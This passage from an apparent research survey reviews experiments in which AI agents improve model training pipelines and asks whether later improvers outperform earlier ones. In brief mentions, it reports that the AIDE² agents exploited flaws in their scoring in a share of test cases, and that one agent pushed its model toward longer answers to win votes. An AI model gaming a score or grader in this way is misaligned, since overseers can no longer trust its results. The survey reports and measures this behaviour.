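| RSI Arena | Notes, code, data and checkpoints | Usually the agent's earlier model, but one agent retrained from the base | No |

Sage-Evolve uses supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. In each round, an agent looks for a weakness in the latest model and proposes new training examples to fix it. The system then starts again from the base model and trains it on the original data, the examples kept so far and the new ones. It keeps the new examples if they raise the score on the target benchmark or on the tests currently guiding the search, provided that the target score doesn't fall by more than half a point. Otherwise, it discards them and records the failure so that the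 agent won't propose them again. The dataset and the record of failures therefore build up over the rounds, but the trained weights don't carry over.

The main experiment compared two versions of this loop on eight benchmarks. In the first, the agent saw only the overall benchmark score. In the second, when progress stalled, the agent could also break the score down, add harder problems or add related tasks. The average result was 66.4 for the first version and 73.7 for the second, with similar amounts of training data. Both versions kept the experiment memory, so the comparison doesn't measure what the memory contributed.

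It does suggest why a record of settings and scores may not be enough. On LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long documents, the restricted agent tried new mixtures of data, a lower learning rate, longer training and a larger batch. Over seven rounds the score rose from 53.4 to 55.0, then levelled off. A breakdown by length showed scores of 68.0 on the shortest documents and 36.8 on the longest. Only 3% of the training examples were in the longest category, compared with 25% of the test questions, and a record of past learning rates would not have revealed this shortage. Adding long examples raised the score on the longest documents to 39.4 and the total to 55.7, and further changes raised the total to 58.1.

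Agents seem to have this difficulty more generally. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small model. Agents started 5,111 training runs across 900 of the attempts. The analysis separates changes of strategy from adjustments within one. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* quotes its conclusion as "execution is solved, rethinking is not".

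Sage-Evolve also revises the agent's own instructions, tools and memory rules when the same failure keeps recurring. It tests each revision by replaying old decisions, and accepts it only if it repairs enough of the failures without spoiling many past successes. At equal budgets, averaged over two underlying models, 38.8% of rounds failed with the initial instructions and 18.3% with the revised ones. Failures due to redundant exploration fell from 7.1% to 3.6% of rounds. This measure is close to the repeated-failure rate that Lin and colleagues proposed.

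The researchers then ran the revised setup, without further changes, on PostTrainBench, where it had to train different models for different tasks. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the average score was 37.2, compared with 30.3 for the benchmark's default setup. With Claude Opus 4.8, it was 42.3, compared with 35.7. This is good evidence that the setup contains reusable knowledge about training, but weaker evidence that the system acquired that knowledge through experience, because the researchers didn't run Sage-Evolve's own initial setup on PostTrainBench. Some of the advantage may have come from what the designers wrote in that initial setup.

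### Learning within a run and between runs

In RSIGym, an agent can change a model's training data, its training settings and its harness, the software through which the model uses tools and carries out tasks. Six agents each made one attempt on each of five benchmarks, and improved the system in 29 of the 30 attempts. Each attempt started from the same base model, so nothing an agent learned on one benchmark was available on the next. Meng and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether the improved systems would help in later cycles.

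The agents did learn from results within an attempt. In eight of ten comparisons with the harness held constant, the more heavily trained candidate scored lower than the less trained or untrained one. For example, Claude Opus 5's candidate solved 11 of 30 terminal tasks with a light update and 9 with a heavier one, and the agent submitted a light update. GPT-6 Astra also settled on a light update in competition mathematics, and Claude Opus 5.5 kept two of its models close to the base weights. Different agents learned a similar lesson separately, and shared records could prevent this repetition. However, the comparisons were small, and heavy training isn't always a mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised a development score on software tasks from 0.344 to 0.600 by training for three passes on 227 examples.

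In the study of RL chains described earlier, Lin suggests that the improving model could eventually choose the training strategy itself, instead of an outside program choosing it. Meng and colleagues tried something similar in a single attempt, with Qwen3.8-27B as both the researcher and the model to improve. On six tasks, fine-tuning on 472 examples raised the model's score from 0.582 to 0.750. On the full set of 37 tasks, the selected model scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567, so a lesson recorded after the six-task test would have been misleading.

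RSI Arena comes closer to a chain of training rounds in which later rounds can draw on earlier ones. Ten agents each had six days to turn the same 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. People then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and three more days, and kept its notes, code, data and checkpoints. Huang and colleagues rated the models in both stages relative to NVIDIA's own assistant, adjusting for length and formatting. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap with NVIDIA's assistant, and the median gain was 28 points. On this scale, a 28-point lead means winning about 54% of votes.

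That is a small gain given the uncertainty. The 95% interval for NVIDIA's assistant in the first stage ran from 990 to 1,200 points, and every gap is measured from that rating. If the rating was 30 points too high, all ten agents would appear to have gained 30 points in the second stage, so the eight improvements are not independent evidence. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the notes, because every agent had its old notes and the second stage added new votes, more time and more computing.

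An agent can build on earlier work without continuing from the last checkpoint. Muse Spark 1.3 trained again from the base model, using the answers that voters had preferred and smaller samples of its earlier data. Its gap narrowed by 60 points, the fourth-largest gain. Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro each ran eleven rounds of DPO in the second stage and were the only two agents whose gaps widened, by 13 and 14 points. Those changes are too small to show harm, but eleven rounds produced no visible gain with voters. Both agents' own tests had shown progress. In MiMo's last comparison on held-out votes, a language-model judge gave the new model 5 wins, 1 loss and 28 ties against the previous one.

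Agents can also learn narrow lessons from their records. One agent decided that answer length was "the only lever" on the votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. The records also contained mistakes. MiMo's reports from the two stages give different numbers of preference pairs for the same first-stage run.

### What happens when researchers remove the memory

Two studies compared agents with and without access to past work, though neither involved post-training a language model. In *Engram*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent tune two of Meta's advertising models. They ran five sessions with the memory system and five without, each allowing 32 trials from the same starting settings. The history came from 227 earlier sessions for one model and 299 for the other. On both models, the agent with memory needed 17 trials to match the average result of the agent without it after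 32.

This directly measures the effort that rediscovery takes. For the first model, the decisive change was raising a learning rate from 0.04 to at least 0.12, beyond the range that the standard tuning guide recommended. All five sessions with memory tried it, starting between trials 10 and 25. Only three of the five without memory found it, between trials 18 and 29, and the other two finished last. The 47% saving doesn't count the earlier sessions, which is reasonable if a company would have run them anyway.

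The kind of memory mattered when the history was less relevant. For the first model, which had 59 past sessions from closely related models, a plain list of past sessions sorted by gain worked about as well as the full system. For the second, which had none, the list gave no clear advantage over no memory, but the full system, which judges whether past evidence applies to the current model, still did better after 32 trials. Li and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the memory becomes more useful as it grows.

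In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), five agents worked through sequences of related prediction and modelling problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started afresh on each one. The main measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 5 minutes and stays there gets 67, while one that reaches it after 15 minutes gets 40.

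All five agents did better on this measure when they kept their history, by between 3.0 and 21.3 points. But the advantage in the best score so far shrank over the run. A quarter of the way through it was 24.0 points, and at the deadline it was 1.2, with only two of the five agents still scoring higher with their history. Qin and colleagues also gave agents notes relevant to the current problem, notes shuffled between problems, or no notes. Relevant notes changed where the agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. If DPO pipelines behave the same way, memory would help most when a team can run only a few trials per round, and a comparison of final scores could miss the benefit.

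In a DPO chain, every round also replaces the model on which the recorded settings worked, so a good record may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. These experiments mostly avoid that problem. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) found, with a 4-billion-parameter language model, that the same update could have different effects depending on the model that received it. Its method rules out updates with known conflicts, tests the remaining candidates on the current model, and uses the full training budget only for those that pass. Given the same information as the alternatives, the method approved fewer harmful updates while keeping beneficial ones, and with the same computing budget it achieved a higher average score across tasks.

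## Experiments that compared an earlier improver with a later one

If a training pipeline has become better at training models, a later version should improve a given starting model more than an earlier version did. None of the experiments below tested this in an ordinary chain of DPO rounds, but they show whether, and under what conditions, a system can become better at making improvements.

Among the studies that claim a better improver, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found four that compared an early improver with a late one, giving both the same starting point and budget: MASS, MetaRSI, STOP and Sivia. In Sivia, a learned updater outperformed the initial one when both revised the same skill. AIDE² also made this kind of comparison but did not claim a better improver, and Hyperagents added one after the census closed.

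### Improvers that train models

The most direct way to apply preference optimisation to an improver is to use a model as the improver and train it on comparisons between its own proposals. Lin and colleagues trained MSCL to choose settings in this way, but they didn't apply an early and a late version of it to the same checkpoint.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) compared earlier and later improvers in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* Their method uses reinforcement learning to discover algorithms that improve a language model. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, Ishibashi and colleagues applied the generators from iterations 1 to 3 to the same seed model, and the result favoured their method. But the paper doesn't state that the budgets were equal, so extra resources may account for some of the advantage.

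Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tested a model that organises its own work. Their system, MASS, starts from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and gives it long research-programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a workflow, a text that divides a task among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy must report back.
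2. The copies carry out the workflow. The model compares the result with its best so far, then revises the workflow.
3. After several revisions, the model carries out the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results.
4. Supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt, produces the next generation of the model.

The first generation might do better than the base model because it writes better workflows or because it carries them out better. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues had the base model carry out its own workflows and the first generation's. They did this for 11 versions of the workflow on each of 12 tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results, and the win rates exclude ties.

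| What differs | Later side | Earlier side | Later side's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | First generation's workflow, base model carries it out | Base model's workflow, base model carries it out | 64% |
| Model that carries it out | First generation's workflow, first generation carries it out | First generation's workflow, base model carries it out | 71% |
| Both | First generation's workflow, first generation carries it out | Base model's workflow, base model carries it out | 80% |

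The first row measures improver gain. Better workflows raise the log-odds of winning by 0.58, and better execution raises them by 0.90. If the judgements follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the combined effect is a win rate of 81%, close to the 80% that the researchers measured. By this rough calculation, about 40% of the first generation's advantage came from better workflows and the rest from doing better work with a given workflow.

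The base model was not a strong improver to begin with. Its results with the first generation's workflows beat its results with no workflow in 63% of comparisons, and beat its results with its own workflows about as often. Its own workflows therefore seem to have been little better than none on average.

The test doesn't show which part of the improver got better. The first generation also judged the results and carried out the trial runs while it was writing its workflows. Its verdicts agreed with the outside models' verdicts 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the base model, so better judging may have contributed. In a separate experiment, giving the base model a stronger judge helped less than adding a stronger workflow writer as well, so Lee and colleagues consider workflow writing the main bottleneck.

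The choice of tasks also weakens the result somewhat. The first generation's training data came from eight of the 12 tasks, and GPT-5.5, one of the two judges, had written all 12. The comparison also stops at the workflows, halfway through a cycle. A complete test would fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on runs from each set of workflows and compare the two models.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared improvers over a complete cycle, including training. The system can write training examples from the past attempts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, edit the model's harness, and fine-tune its weights. A scheduler decides which of these to do next. The system runs in terms, each with a fixed budget, and after each term another agent reads the record and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The Qwen model plays all these roles, so no stronger model guides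 the process.

After the first term, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. They ran the original improver on one and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same limits on tokens, GPU time, running time and number of candidates. Averaged over four benchmarks and five random seeds, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver's advantage was 1.6 points on terminal tasks, 1.7 on software repairs, 2.6 on science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics. Because it did better on all four benchmarks, chance is a less likely explanation, although the results aren't independent because they come from the same runs.

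This is the clearest evidence among these studies that a system that trains weights can get better at training them. But the rewritten part is the instructions for choosing and carrying out the steps. Both copies started the comparison with identical weights, so the extra 2.3 points came from better instructions rather than a better-trained model. The equal budget also excludes the rewriting of the instructions, which Tan and colleagues count separately.

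### Improvers made of code

An improver can also be an ordinary program that calls a language model whose weights never change, so researchers can swap improvers by running a different program. Zelikman and colleagues (2024) introduced STOP, in which a program that improves other programs also edits its own code. They tested the original and self-edited versions on the same new tasks, with the same initial solutions and equal budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the self-edited version did better when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Whether self-editing produces a better improver can therefore depend on how capable the underlying model is.

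AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, for example by training a more accurate model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code and keeps the new version if it gets better results on hidden data at the same cost. The main run used an outer agent that engineers had developed over two years.

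In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' own agent. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. It exploited flaws in its scoring in 32% of test cases, down from 55% for the initial agent.

The researchers then ran what they call an ignition test, to find out whether a discovered agent could run the outer loop better than the engineers' agent that had discovered it. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run and started six new runs of 50 steps each from it. In three runs, this agent also did the rewriting, and the average final grade was 0.780. In the other three, the engineers' agent did the rewriting, and the average was 0.782.

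The paper calls this result inconclusive, and three runs per side are too few to settle it. The main run accepted seven rewrites, but two repeats of it accepted only two and four, so the process varies a great deal. There may also have been little left to gain, because both averages are close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. The discovered agent did get near its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but with so few runs that could also be chance.

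The AIDE² researchers could not show that the better research agent was also a better improver, although their setup should have favoured that result. The inner and outer loops both consist of editing code to raise a score, so an agent that gets better at the inner task has practised much of what the outer task requires.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found a much larger effect. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The system keeps an archive of past versions and usually builds on those that have scored well. The researchers first ran it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to maths Olympiad problems.

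Their measure is close to the g(s, I) defined at the start of this report. A fixed meta agent gets 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. The researchers pick the new agent with the highest score on separate validation problems and measure how much its test accuracy improves on the starting agent's. In the original experiment, they moved the evolved task agent and meta agent together, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count it as a swap test. The November 2026 version of the paper adds the missing combinations. The table gives the median gain over five runs, with 95% intervals.

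| | Initial meta agent | Evolved meta agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial task agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Evolved task agent | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The top row shows a swap test, and the difference is far too large to be noise. The evolved meta agent did about equally well from either starting point, so the improvement didn't depend on a task agent that had evolved alongside it. The evolved programs had added records of past scores and a memory of what had worked, and Zhang and colleagues think these features explain the gain.

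The initial task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the underlying language model knew nothing about mathematics. Part of the rise to 0.620 must therefore come from fixing the format, which the initial meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts. For comparison, an existing human-designed grader for this task scored 0.670.

### What the comparisons establish

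The table puts the six comparisons side by side, with the earlier improver's result first where there are two figures.

| System | Earlier and later improver | Common starting point | Budget and repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | Generators from iterations 1 to 3 | One seed model | Equal budgets not stated | Favours the method |
| MASS | Base model and first generation, as writers of workflows | The base model, on 12 tasks | 11 versions per task; one model per generation | Later workflows win 64% of comparisons |
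| MetaRSI | Original and rewritten instructions | The system after one term | Equal limits; five seeds | 4.9 and 7.2 points gained |
| STOP | Original and self-improved program | Same tasks and initial solutions | Equal budgets | Better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| AIDE² | Engineers' agent and discovered agent | The discovered agent's code | 50 steps; three seeds each | Final grades of 0.782 and 0.780 |
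| Hyperagents | Initial and evolved meta agent | Initial task agent | 50 attempts; five runs | 0.0 and 0.620 gained |

Improver gain is therefore possible. MetaRSI and Hyperagents provide the best evidence, because both compared improvers from the same starting point over repeated runs, and Hyperagents used a task that the improver had never worked on. Nearly all the measured gains came from changes to the text or code that directs a language model. MASS is an exception, because fine-tuning changed the improver's weights, and the work of Ishibashi and colleagues may be another.

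The later improver's advantage also seems to depend on how good the earlier one was. The initial meta agent in Hyperagents could hardly improve anything, and MASS's base model wrote workflows that were little better than using no workflow. In AIDE², the earlier improver had taken two years to engineer, and the later one had no clear advantage over it. Six systems with different tasks and measures can't establish a general rule, but a weak improver may well be easier to beat. DPO pipelines usually start from recipes that people have already tuned, so they may have less room for this kind of gain than the initial hyperagent had.

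### Why these results don't carry over to ordinary repeated DPO

Each of these systems can change something that directs its later improvements, but an ordinary DPO chain can't change its recipe. The loss, β, the number of samples and the stopping rule stay as an engineer wrote them, so a test that swapped the first-round recipe for the third-round one would compare two identical recipes. Only the parts of the improver that use the latest checkpoint can change.

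These parts change as a side effect of training on something else. DPO makes preferred answers more probable, whether or not they would help train another model, so a support assistant that learns to answer questions about refunds gets no practice at choosing preference pairs. AIDE², by contrast, keeps a rewrite only if the new agent gets better results when it improves code, so its outer loop selects for skill at making improvements.

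MASS shows that such a side effect can occur. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on runs in which it carried out tasks, and it also became better at writing workflows and judging results. But those runs gave it relevant practice, because in 98 of the 114 that the researchers examined, one copy of the model used code that another copy had written, and workflows have to plan this kind of cooperation. A DPO chain might have a similar effect if it were trained on complete research tasks, but this is less likely if it were trained on short answers.

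Zhang and colleagues also give an example of good results without a transferable improver. In an older system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure decides what the agent should change about itself. When the researchers adapted that procedure by hand to each task, the system scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372, and neither difference was statistically significant. But when the researchers moved the older system's agents to mathematics grading, their median gain after 50 attempts was zero, which no one could have predicted from the first two tasks' scores alone. The agents probably failed largely because the hand-made adaptations did not carry over to the new task.

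None of the six comparisons tests the closest equivalent for DPO, in which an early and a late checkpoint would each write and grade preference pairs to train the same original model.

### Whether the gains compound

None of these studies shows improver gains that grow from one generation to the next. MASS completed two cycles. The first generation beat the base model in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second beat the first in 60.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a better optimiser and judge may partly explain the larger second step. But those figures come from comparing finished models on three tasks, and a fixed process can also gain more in its second round than in its first. The test that swapped workflows covered only the base model and the first generation.

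MetaRSI ran for five terms, once with updates to the improver and once without. The total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. Tan and colleagues describe this as compounding, in the sense that the lead kept growing. But the advantage within each term shrank, from 2.3 points in the second term (7.2 against 4.9) to 0.7 in the fifth (1.4 against 0.7). This doesn't prove the improver had stopped getting better, because by then the two versions were working on different systems, and the more advanced one had less room to improve.

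Hyperagents' test of continued improvement was also indecisive. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and let the meta agent keep changing. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the initial one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The large advantage after 50 attempts had nearly disappeared, so the evolved meta agent may have sped up early progress more than it raised the highest achievable score. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

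Another system, RSIFlow, has a design better suited to this question. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that its developers applied the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial task agent. The evolving meta agent did better, but no equal budget was stated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't report whether the advantage grew from round to round.

Such tests are rare partly because they take a long time to run. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for 100 steps, so at that pace each 50-step run in the ignition test would take about four days. Comparing four successive improvers with eight runs each would take 128 days of running time, although a team with enough computers could do the runs in parallel.
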